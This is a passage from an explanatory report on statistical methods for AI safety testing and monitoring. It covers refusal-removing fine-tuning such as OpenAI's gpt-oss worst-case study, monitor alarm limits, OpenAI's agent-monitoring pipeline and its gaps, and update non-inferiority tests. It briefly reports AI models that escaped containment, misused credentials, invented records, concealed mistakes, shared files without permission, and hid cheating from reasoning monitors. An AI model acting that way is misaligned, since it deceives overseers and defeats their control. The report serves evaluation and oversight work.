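| Fragile Mistral-7B | 94.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model scored higher on safety than the ordinary one, so a customer choosing by those scores would have picked the fragile model.

Bakman and colleagues built this fragility into their models deliberately, and they do not claim that normal training produces it. Their method failed with a much smaller training step. The ordinary models stayed fairly stable, although Mistral's drop of 6.6 points after a single step on school maths is probably more than noise. The theorem covers what is possible but not how common it is. An honest developer has little reason to think its own model is this fragile, but an organisation that downloads weights from a stranger has more reason to worry.

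The theorem also doesn't rule out effective testing after an update. AdvBench exposed both fragile models once Bakman and colleagues had trained them on Alpaca. A developer could therefore tune copies of its model on several typical data sets and test the copies before releasing the model. The results would be useful evidence but no guarantee, because a developer that tuned only on school maths would have considered the fragile Llama model safe.

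### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can also use fine-tuning to measure how dangerous a model could become. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) trained the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before the company published the models' weights in August 2025. When releasing earlier open models, some developers reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about how dangerous an attacker could make it.

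Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods, removed nearly all of the model's refusals and gave it web access for biology tasks.

On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%, so the released model's score did not measure its knowledge. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

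In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, and further training on hacking did little to improve those skills.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the tuned model did not reach the High level in either area. Wallace and colleagues had compared it mainly with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. The tuned model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and on that one it was one point better. The two models did about equally well on tests by SecureBio.

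This comparison is only as reliable as the earlier judgement about o3. OpenAI had by then treated another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 may have been close to the threshold. Wallace and colleagues also say that a real attacker might do better, for example with more data and more sophisticated software. They work for OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, but they published enough detail for outsiders to criticise the test.

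The result doesn't automatically apply to later open models. A developer can use o3 as a reference only while its fine-tuned model does no better than o3. For a stronger model, the developer would have to measure the distance to the threshold directly. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

### The worst version users can reach

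OpenAI's test follows the sensible principle that a limit should apply to the most dangerous version of a model that users can reach. In the invented example, the elicitation correction was 6 points. Suppose an attacker with the weights could gain 12 points by training the model for the dangerous task, and that this gain has a standard uncertainty of 6 points.

| | Without users' fine-tuning | With published weights |
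|---|---|---|
| Corrected estimate for a score of 42% | 48% | 54% |
| Combined uncertainty | 6.5 points | 7.9 points |
| Chance of being over the threshold | 38% | 69% |
| Acceptance limit for irreversible release | 24% | 13% |

The developer has the same 84 solved tasks in both cases, but the model is now probably over the threshold.

The principle is strongest for deliberate misuse, because attackers choose the version that suits them and an average over all versions would hide the danger. It is weaker for accidents. A hospital that tunes a model does not look for the variant most likely to mislead its patients, so the developer should weight each possible accidental failure by its likelihood.

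A few spot checks are still not enough to catch fine-tuning that removes refusals by accident. Suppose one in every 200 customer variants loses its refusals. Among 1,000 variants, the developer should expect five bad ones, but a random sample of 20 would miss them all about 90% of the time. The developer can run a short automatic test on every variant hosted on its own servers before the customer uses it.

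Cost is a fair objection, since few developers can spend a million dollars attacking their own model. But in OpenAI's biology test, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web access. A smaller developer could first test a version that doesn't refuse and has good tools, and pay for specialist training only if the result came close to the threshold. If it can't afford even that, it can still release the model through an interface.

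Developers of open models also argue that a release adds little risk if similar models are already available. OpenAI gave this marginal risk considerable weight for gpt-oss and found that another open model already scored at or near its level on most biology tests. The argument is reasonable for a single release but fails as a general rule. If the best open model scores 20% and each new one is allowed to score 3 points higher than the last, ten releases can bring the score to 50%. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A developer therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with existing models.

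Barnett and Thiergart raise the hardest objection, that a better method could always bring out more capability. As with other upper bounds, the developer can specify an attacker and a budget, then check whether more effort still helps. None of the additional methods Wallace and colleagues tried in cybersecurity improved the score by more than four points. They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

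A serious weakness of a fixed budget is that attacks on published weights become cheaper while the weights stay available. If the cost of an attack halves every year, an attack that costs $1 million at release costs $125,000 three years later. The developer should therefore test against a larger budget than attackers are likely to have on the day of release. It also can't count on safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning, because researchers later got around several of them in work that Bakman and colleagues cite.

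## Alarm limits in monitoring after release

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can monitor the model after release. Before release, the developer checks whether the model is below a limit. Afterwards, it also needs to know whether something has changed and whether the model is doing harm now. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a chapter on AI in academic medical centres, describes the question after release as whether a model still performs well enough to stay in use.

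An alarm limit is the level of a monitored score or rate at which the developer has to respond. A release test leads to one decision, while a monitor makes millions a day, so even a tiny error rate produces many errors.

### Single interactions and rates

A developer can monitor single interactions to detect and stop harm in one conversation or one run of an AI agent. It can also monitor the rate of harmful events across all interactions. A rise in the rate may mean that an update went wrong or that attackers have found a new jailbreak.

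Developers need both the alerts and the monthly rate. A user who splits a dangerous request into 20 harmless-looking questions may never trigger an alert. But one successful attack on a power grid would hardly change the monthly rate, and the developer can't wait a month to respond to it.

### What release tests leave unknown

If a model fails in none of n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate p at which this would happen only one time in 20:

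(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in 10,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At ten million interactions a day, a model within that bound could still fail about 3,000 times a day. To show at the same confidence level that the model fails less than once a day on average, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

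Even that many trials would help only if they resembled real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

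Hospitals have the same problem with much simpler models. The vendor of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, reported an AUC of about 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Researchers at Michigan Medicine measured only 0.63 on their own patients, and hundreds of health systems had adopted the model before that result came out, according to *Evaluation and Monitoring*.

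A developer can try to forecast rare failures from a small test by estimating how likely the model is to fail on each prompt, instead of only recording whether it failed. In an invented test, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in a million chance. The highest chance grows in proportion to the number of prompts. If this pattern continued, the riskiest of ten million prompts would produce a harmful answer one time in 1,000, so the developer would have a warning without having seen a failure.

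The forecast is very sensitive to the shape of the trend. If the curve were one and a half times as steep on a log scale beyond 10,000 prompts, the highest chance would be about 3% instead of 0.1%. The method also assumes that customers' prompts resemble the test prompts, but attackers' prompts often don't.

OpenAI uses AI agents to search for rare failures by changing tasks step by step until a model misbehaves. The searches found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use, because it deliberately looks for failures.

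### Base rates and the number of reviewers

Suppose customers have ten million interactions a day with the invented developer's model, and one in 100,000 is harmful. The developer's monitor detects 90% of the harmful interactions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it produces

true alerts = 10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.9 = 90

false alerts = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are for harmful interactions, although the monitor correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless ones. This is because the base rate, the share of all interactions that are harmful, is so low that false alarms outnumber harmful interactions.

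The developer can raise the alarm limit so that only higher scores trigger an alert. This reduces false alerts, but more harmful interactions go undetected. The table assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless interactions follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that a reviewer can check 100 alerts a day, at about five minutes each.

| False alarms among harmless interactions | Harmful cases detected, out of 100 a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers needed |
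|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1,001 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 101 |
| 0.01% | 74 | 1,000 | 7% | 11 |
| 0.001% | 54 | 100 | 35% | 2 |

Moving from the 0.01% limit to the 0.1% limit catches 16 more harmful cases and adds 9,000 false alerts a day. Each extra case caught therefore comes with about 560 false alerts, which take about 47 hours to review. That much review is worthwhile to catch an attack on a hospital but not a spam email, so the developer should set different alarm limits for different kinds of harm.

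The limit also has to match the number of reviewers, because a more sensitive monitor can catch less harm if they can't read all its alerts. If the developer kept the 0.1% limit but had only 11 reviewers, those reviewers could check about one alert in nine and would find about ten harmful cases a day. With the 0.01% limit, they would find 74.

Another way to save reviewers' time is to add a second, more expensive check. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, 81 true and 100 false alerts remain, enough work for two people. But the developer misses 19 harmful cases a day instead of ten, and will miss more if the same trick gets past both checks.

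According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI's system first uses small classifiers to scan the model's internal activity and flag possible concerns. An AI reviewer then reads the flagged agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the case, and for sensitive work a further step compares the transcript with network logs before alerting a person.

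Base rates also make the raw number of alerts a poor measure of harm. If harm doubled in the invented example, daily alerts would rise from 10,090 to 10,180, but nobody would notice because chance alone moves the count by about 100 from day to day. The cases reviewers confirm would double from 90 to 180, well beyond their normal variation of about nine, so the developer should set its alarm limit for rates on confirmed cases.

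### Why daily tests mislead

A developer might test every day whether the rate of confirmed cases has risen, using the usual 5% significance level. If nothing has changed, each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 30 independent daily tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup> = 79%

A stricter daily level of 0.17% would bring the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days back to 5%. But monitoring has no planned end, and after a year the chance would be 46%.

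If the developer pools the data and retests everything collected so far each morning, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly because the tests overlap, but it still approaches 100% with unlimited checks. An ordinary test assumes that the sample size was fixed beforehand, and a developer that reacts the first time the results look bad breaks that assumption.

### Confidence sequences and sequential tests

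A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated after every observation, with at most a 5% chance that any of them ever excludes the true rate. The developer can therefore check the intervals as often as it likes and stop at any time without raising the chance of error above 5%.

The guarantee comes from a betting argument. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the failure rate is some value p. If the claim is true and the odds are fair, the chance that the gambler ever holds 20 dollars is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore reject any value of p against which the gambler has reached 20 dollars, and the values that remain form the interval. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, use a version that spreads the gambler's stake evenly over all possible failure rates. If none of n interactions has failed, their upper bound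 is approximately

ln(20 × (n + 1)) / n

After 10,000 interactions without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 12 in 10,000 if the developer can check the results at any time, four times the bound from a single test. The developer would need about 46,000 interactions without a failure to lower it to 3 in 10,000. This matters less for a popular service, which can collect the extra data within minutes, than for a developer that has to pay an expert to label each interaction.

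A sequential test applies the same idea to an alarm. Say the developer tolerates four confirmed serious incidents a week and wants to know if the rate has risen to six. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it each week by how much better a rate of six explains the week's count k than a rate of four does:

factor = (6/4)<sup>k</sup> × e<sup>−(6 − 4)</sup>

A week with four incidents multiplies the score by 0.69, and a week with seven multiplies it by 2.3. The developer raises the alarm at a score of 20. Seven incidents in each of three consecutive weeks would bring the score to 12, and a fourth such week would set off the alarm. If the true rate stays at or below four incidents a week, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

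The drawback is delay. If the rate is six from the start, the alarm takes about seven weeks on average. A similar test for a doubling to eight would take about two weeks. The delay is much shorter for frequent events, and a rise from 90 to 135 confirmed cases a day would usually set off an alarm within a day. Sequential tests are therefore weakest for rare and severe harm, where the developer has to respond to each incident.

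A long quiet period lengthens the detection delay. After ten weeks at the tolerated rate, the score has typically fallen to about 0.02, and a later rise to six a week would take almost 16 weeks to detect. A common remedy, CUSUM, resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The developer can then no longer guarantee that a false alarm will probably never occur, but can control the average time between false alarms. If the alarm limit is a score of 20, that average is at least 20 weeks. Raising the limit to 200 increases the minimum average to 200 weeks, but also increases the detection delay from about seven weeks to 12.

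Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), whom Usama and Qadir cite, developed sequential tests for the risk of a deployed model, meaning its average loss or error rate. The test compares live use with the results before release, and it allows for uncertainty in both. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on live risk > upper bound on risk before release + tolerated increase

If a model failed 20 of 1,000 labelled cases before release, its measured failure rate is 2% and the upper bound is 2.9%. With a tolerated increase of one percentage point, the developer raises an alarm once it is confident that the live rate is above 3.9%. If the live rate is really 5%, a confidence sequence would need about 5,300 labelled cases to show this. At 200 labels a day, that takes almost four weeks. (Each bound has a 5% chance of error, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.)

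The guarantees depend on assumptions that live traffic can easily violate. Usama and Qadir assume that inputs are independent draws from the same distribution and that the developer did not use them to train or choose the model. But one attacker may send thousands of similar requests, which are not independent, and the distribution of inputs differs between weekdays and weekends. Counting incidents by user or by attack campaign makes independence more plausible. Sequential methods correct for repeated checks of the data, but not for dependent data or bad labels.

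### Delayed and missing labels

These tests need labels, which are judgements of whether each interaction was harmful. Some labels arrive late because nobody can recognise the harm at first. For example, a company may not notice for weeks that an AI agent has leaked its data.

If the developer counts unlabelled interactions as harmless, recent weeks will always look safer than older ones. It can correct for this if it knows how quickly labels usually arrive:

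estimated incidents = confirmed incidents / share usually confirmed by now

If the developer usually confirms 40% of incidents within a week and has confirmed six from last week, the total for that week is probably about 15. This estimate will be wrong if the delay in confirming incidents changes, for example because attackers have become better at hiding the damage.

Other labels never arrive, because reviewers normally see only what the monitor has flagged. They learn about its false alarms but not its misses. Developers can estimate the misses by checking a random sample of unflagged interactions. OpenAI sends 5% of the activity that passes its first check to the AI reviewer. In the invented example, with the 0.1% limit, the monitor misses ten harmful interactions a day, or 300 in a 30-day month. A 5% sample would contain about 15 of them, and the developer could multiply by 20 to estimate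 a total of 300, with a standard uncertainty of about 77. The estimate includes only misses that the second check recognises, so if it recognises half of them, the estimate will be about half the true number.

Users' reactions can also stand in for labels. Sheahan describes how reasoning models can find unknown misbehaviour by examining users' responses to a model. Hospitals can track how often staff reject a model's recommendations, though *Evaluation and Monitoring* warns that a high rate may mean either that the model is inaccurate or that the software presents good advice badly. Reactions are least useful for detecting deliberate misuse, because users who get the harmful help they wanted have no reason to complain.

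### Changes in use

The rate of harm can change even if the model doesn't. *Evaluation and Monitoring* distinguishes covariate drift, in which the mix of inputs changes, from concept drift, in which the same inputs become associated with different outcomes. The COVID-19 pandemic changed the relationship between patients' data and their outcomes, so models trained on older data became less reliable even though their predictions looked as confident as before. Faults in the data pipeline can look like either kind of drift, but they have fixable technical causes.

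A change in how people use a service can raise the overall rate of harmful cases enough to look like the effect of a bad update. In a hypothetical service, 10% of interactions are programming tasks, with five harmful cases per million, and the rest have 0.5 per million. The overall rate is 0.95 per million. If programming grows to 30% of interactions, the overall rate almost doubles to 1.85 per million, although the rate within each group is unchanged.

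To find out whether the model has changed, the developer can recalculate the rate with the old mix of 10% and 90%. OpenAI does something similar when it has different models continue the same fixed set of real conversations. But the alarm limit for harm should apply to the rate with the actual mix, because that is the rate at which people are harmed. The recalculated rate helps the developer decide whether to withdraw an update or strengthen the safeguards for programming tasks.

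Drift can affect the monitor too. If customers begin to write about a new subject and the false alarm rate rises from 0.10% to 0.11%, the invented developer gets 1,000 extra alerts a day, whereas if harm doubled, it would get only 90 more. A monitor can also raise fewer alerts because part of the traffic no longer reaches it, as happened at Anthropic, whose bioweapon classifiers did not run on millions of contractor chats. Developers should therefore count how many interactions the monitor has checked and set a separate alarm for unexplained falls in that number.

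### OpenAI's figures from August to November 2026

OpenAI has published more about its monitoring than most developers have about theirs. It produced almost all of the figures itself, and most of them concern training and internal use, which it monitors more closely than customers' use.

| Stage of the response | OpenAI's figure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a real escape in September | Alert within 15 minutes, and human review three minutes later | How many escapes the monitors missed |
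| Detecting the Hugging Face attack in a replay | Alert about 30 minutes after the first escape | How the monitors would do on an attack they were not improved to catch |
| Reaching staff | Usually within 15 minutes for high-priority alerts, when paging is on | How long the slowest alerts take |
| Deciding | Staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | How often they pause, and how often the alert was false |
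| Stopping the model | At most 35 seconds after the instruction | How often OpenAI has used the control |
| Computing cost | Roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored activity | How much harm this prevents |

The replay's alert came at a point more than 30 hours before the real attack breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have been enough time to intervene. However, OpenAI had improved the system after the attack and knew what to look for, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the replay, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), a news report in Spanish. The original evaluations had run without monitors for misaligned behaviour.

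The replay and the September escape were not randomly chosen cases. The September escape is on record because the monitors caught it. Even if the two cases had been independent and randomly chosen, two detections out of two would only show, with 95% confidence, that the detection rate is above 22%.

An early alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity on June 27, weeks before the breach, and that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

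False alarms still limit how OpenAI responds to alerts. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page a responder at any hour. Alerts from most other work reach staff only during office hours, so one raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait until 9 a.m. on Monday. That 63-hour delay is twice the head start in the replay. OpenAI has also turned off paging for internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would do so whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

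*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI built Control Room, its 35-second control for stopping jobs, to refuse all requests for model output if the control itself breaks down. The 35 seconds begin only once a person or monitoring system has decided to stop a job. If detecting a problem takes half an hour and deciding to stop takes another half hour, the 35 seconds are about 1% of the total time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results for the control or how many false alerts led to a stop.

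After release, OpenAI monitors how customers use tools with the models it rates Critical in cybersecurity. The system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can send the alerts to their own security teams. NDTV Profit reports that the system does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers. This approach helps when an agent goes beyond what an honest user wanted, but it does little against malicious users, so OpenAI needs other checks for them. It also leaves the company with few confirmed cases from which to calculate a rate. Diario TI adds that the system covers only one of OpenAI's two main interfaces for developers, and that promises not to store some customers' data can limit what it can monitor.

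The most important missing figure is the miss rate on real traffic. OpenAI reports that monitors based on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, partly because it had tuned the instructions for Sol. It tested them on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, and did not publish the detection rates. Without a detection rate, nobody can interpret a quiet month. If a monitor has confirmed no cases of some harm in n interactions, the upper bound on the rate is

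3 / (n × detection rate)

For 100 million interactions, the bound is about 3 per 100 million if the detection rate is 90% and 30 per 100 million if it is 10%.

The incident reports that OpenAI began publishing in September can't fill this gap. The first six describe cases such as models concealing mistakes or sharing files without permission. OpenAI warns that these are individual cases, not evidence of how often misalignment occurs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

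Any detection rate may also be temporary. OpenAI has observed models that kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning, after training penalised reasoning that revealed the cheating. OpenAI therefore does not change a model's reward when a monitor flags it during training. This removes one incentive to hide cheating, but the developer still has to measure the detection rate again for each new model.

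### Revising the estimates made before release

Live data can quickly replace a weak estimate of how often a system causes harm. Before release, the hypothetical developer knew only that the failure rate was probably below 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 a day. In the first month, reviewers confirm 2,700 harmful cases among 300 million interactions and estimate from the random sample that the monitor missed another 300. That makes 3,000 cases a month, or one in 100,000. The statistical uncertainty is only about 3%, so the main doubt is whether the second check detects the cases the monitor missed.

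The comparison also helps predict the next model's failure rate. If release tests predicted one failure in 500,000 interactions and live use produced one in 100,000, the tests underestimated the rate by a factor of five. The developer should multiply the next model's predicted rate by about five and allow for wide uncertainty, because it has made only one such comparison and the next model may recognise more often that it is being tested.

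Live data can correct an estimate of capability mainly upward. If a customer builds better tools for the invented model, and the developer reruns its 200 tasks with them and scores 52% instead of 42%, the elicitation gap was at least 10 points, not the 6 the developer had assumed, and the model is over the 50% threshold. A year without successful misuse is weak evidence of low capability, because few people may have tried. OpenAI also points out that safeguards that block misbehaviour limit what a developer can learn about how the model would act without them.

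## Testing whether an old result holds after an update

Months after its release tests, the hypothetical developer wants to replace its deployed model with a fine-tuned version. Such updates can follow each other quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another for Luna dated October 29. The latter came about five weeks after OpenAI added the two models to its safety report on GPT-6 Astra. With each update, a developer has to decide whether its earlier findings still apply.

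### What a result depends on

A test result describes one system, tested in one way at one time.

| The result depends on | Changes that can invalidate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning or further training | A medical fine-tune that weakens refusals |
| System prompt and settings | New standing instructions, more reasoning effort | A user who chooses more effort than the developer tested |
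| Tools | Internet access, better software for agents | The invented model, which solves 52% of its tasks with a customer's tools |
| Safeguards | A filter that fails or doesn't run | Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, which missed millions of chats |
| Test version | New tasks, a different grader, a corrected setup | METR's revised tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% |
| Date | A new attack, new kinds of user, new rules in the environment | A jailbreak that someone publishes after release |

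Only the first row involves a change in the weights, so a developer that retests only after retraining will miss the changes in the other rows. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots and other machines that act in the physical world, has a similar list. It includes calibration, communication and the behaviour of the people around the machine.

Test settings can matter even on the day of release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports on an August update to the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort, which accounts for most use, and the capability tests at the highest. The update also gave paying users a slider to adjust the effort, so the safety scores don't directly apply to the answers they get at higher settings.

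Test results can also change when the model doesn't. In September, OpenAI corrected its published health scores for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the tests. OpenAI also warns that scores from its older reports are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and data sets change. To compare two versions of a model fairly, a developer has to run both on the current test, so it has to keep the old version in working order.

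### A new rule that made tested programs unsafe

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a change outside the model. They had AI models repeatedly edit small programs that handle protected actions, such as opening a file. One goal was to make the programs use fewer resources. Each new version had to pass every test before it could replace the previous one.

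For example, the original program checked the user's permission before every action. A second version stored the answer and checked again only when the user's access token changed. Both passed the tests. After four rounds of editing, the researchers introduced a condition where permission could also depend on a grant held elsewhere. Revoking that grant didn't change the token, so the second version kept using its stored answer.

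Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 became unsafe under the new conditions. All the unedited originals remained correct. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail by not completing permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The researchers call these saved programs checkpoints, but they are not saved model weights. The 22 failures are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, since a different new rule might have broken a different editor's programs.

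Repeating the old tests would not have revealed the problem, because none of them included the new condition. Relying on old scores made the problem worse in a second experiment, where a selection system chose which program to run from an archive. With stored scores, the system ended with an unsafe program in 22 of 48 cases, although every affected archive contained a correct one. When Zhang and colleagues updated the scores with the current tests, all 48 selected programs were correct on those tests. On a separate set of tests, three of the 48 were still unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores.

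Some programs that had most recently passed the old tests also failed the new ones. So a developer that wants to return to an earlier version after a bad update has to test that version under current conditions too.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The UK AI Security Institute ran its simulated network attack ten times with each of two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The older checkpoint completed the attack three times and the newer one six times.

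Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the checkpoints were equally capable. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the 20 attempts, the older checkpoint would get three or fewer of them 18.5% of the time. Doubling this to include equally uneven results in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.37, so the difference is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

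That doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally capable. An approximate 95% interval for the change in the success rate runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60, so the data don't establish whether the rate changed or stayed the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, the institute would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint.

A developer that treats "no significant difference" as a pass benefits from small tests, because they rarely produce significant differences. OpenAI used this standard for its August update, saying the new model performed "comparably" if the difference was not statistically significant. On difficult requests about extremism, the share of safe answers from ChatGPT's main model fell from 94.3% to 90.6%, which OpenAI classed as comparable. The scores would fit a test of only 53 prompts, with three unsafe answers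 before the update and five after. In that case, the data would be compatible with a true drop of up to 12 percentage points.

The same problem can affect the evidence used to dismiss a bad result. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable answers fell significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI had seen no increase in bad responses in an experiment with live users, and planned to keep monitoring and investigate why the results differed. The live experiment is more realistic, but reassuring only if it was large enough to detect an increase that matters.

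### Non-inferiority tests

A developer can use a non-inferiority test to check whether the new version is worse than the old one by no more than a margin the developer fixed beforehand. For a dangerous capability, "worse" means a higher score. The developer has to show that any deterioration is within the margin, so a test with too little data fails.

Suppose the invented developer runs both versions on the same 200 tasks.

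| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeded | 72 | 12 |
| Old version failed | 20 | 96 |

The new version gains 20 tasks and loses 12, so it solves 92 tasks, or 46%. Tasks with the same result for both versions don't affect the difference:

change = (20 − 12) / 200 = 4 points

standard error = √(20 + 12 − (20 − 12)² / 200) / 200 = 2.8 points

upper bound = 4 + 1.645 × 2.8 = 8.6 points

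The developer can be 95% confident that the rise is no more than 8.6 points. This limit is above the developer's margin of 5 points, so the developer can't carry over the old finding. An ordinary significance test on the same data gives a p-value of 0.22, and a developer that used it would have called the two versions comparable.

The new version needs its own assessment. With the 6-point elicitation correction, its estimated ability is 52%, and the chance that it exceeds the threshold rises from 38% to about 62%.

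Using the same tasks for both versions makes the test much more precise. With two separate sets of 200 tasks, the standard error would be 5.0 points and the upper bound would be 12.2 instead of 8.6. The calculation above treats the tasks as independent. If the changes within each family of five tasks have a correlation of 0.1, the upper bound rises from 8.6 to 9.5.

A developer can fail a non-inferiority test even when the update had no real effect. If the results on 32 tasks still changed by chance, the developer would pass only a little more than half the time. The developer would need about 400 tasks for an 80% chance of passing. Running each task several times would also help, because some of the 32 changes may come from randomness in the model's answers rather than from the update.

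The margin should depend on how far the old score was below the acceptance limit. A model that scored 28% against a limit of 33% has 5 points of room. The invented model's score of 42% was already above the limit, so a successful test would have shown that the score was still roughly right but would not have made the model acceptable.

### Drift over many updates

Suppose each of ten updates raises the invented model's score by 2 points, and the developer tests each version only against its predecessor. With a large enough test, the developer can show each time that the rise is below 5 points, so all ten updates pass even though the score has risen from 42% to 62%.

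The test allowed this because its guarantees add up. If M is the margin and s₀, s₁, …, s<sub>k</sub> are the true scores of successive versions, the developer has shown at each step that

s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>i−1</sub> ≤ M

Adding the k inequalities cancels every score except the first and last:

s<sub>k</sub> − s₀ ≤ k × M

Ten updates, each with a 5-point margin, could therefore change the score by up to 50 points. To keep the total change within 5 points, the developer could reduce the margin to half a point per update. But a margin one-tenth as wide requires 100 times as many tasks, or about 40,000 instead of 400.

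The better remedy is to compare every new version with the one the developer originally assessed, which limits s<sub>k</sub> − s₀ to M directly. In the example, the true rise reaches 4 points after the second update. With 1,000 tasks, the upper bound on that rise would be about 6 points, so the update would typically fail the test.

OpenAI's August figures show how much the choice of reference can matter. On deliberately difficult prompts requesting sexual content involving minors, the share of safe answers was 99.1% for the May version of ChatGPT's default model, 93.9% for the June version and 92.2% for its August replacement. OpenAI compared August with June, a drop of 1.7 points, and found no significant difference. The drop from May to August was 6.9 points, most of it between the May and June versions. The version before May scored only 82.9%, so the decline isn't a long-term trend.

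A developer that compares a new version with the original still has to check it against the threshold. Suppose a new elicitation method raises both versions' scores by 10 points. The difference between them is unchanged, so the new version passes the non-inferiority test even if both scores are now over the threshold. The developer has to correct the original finding before applying it to the new version.

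### Declared change envelopes

A non-inferiority test measures an average, which can stay the same while many individual answers change. In November 2026, Usama and Qadir proposed a way to test whether an update changed a model only where its developer intended.

Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update should affect, such as medical questions. These inputs are the declared change envelope. The developer publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text. Otherwise the developer could wait until after training and define the envelope to include whatever had changed.

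The developer then runs the old and new versions on the same inputs. Any decision that differs outside the envelope counts as leakage, even if the new answer is better:

leakage = changed decisions outside the envelope / all inputs outside the envelope

The developer uses a confidence sequence, as in monitoring, so that it has at most a 5% chance of issuing a certificate if the true leakage is above a chosen tolerance. Nobody has to label the answers as right or wrong, so the developer can use ordinary traffic. Certifying a tolerance of 2% takes 451 inputs if nothing has leaked, and typically about 2,340 if the true leakage is 1%.

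This guarantee depends on the same assumptions about the inputs as in monitoring. It also requires answers that a computer can compare.

Usama and Qadir tested the idea mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions, with models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Their narrow updates had broad effects, and only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the envelope. When they trained a Qwen model on medical questions, 9.9% of its answers on other subjects changed. On those subjects, 7.7% of the answers switched between right and wrong, even though average accuracy rose by 1.1 points.

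Another update taught the models to file science and technology news under business. Business was always option C in the training questions, and the Qwen model began to choose C on unrelated questions too. Its accuracy outside news fell by 10.5 points.

Ordinary precautions, such as training less, did not reduce the leakage enough without losing much of the intended change. A method called anchoring worked better. During training, it penalises the new version for departing from the old version's answers on a set of unlabelled questions.

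| Update | Model | Leakage with ordinary training | Leakage with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
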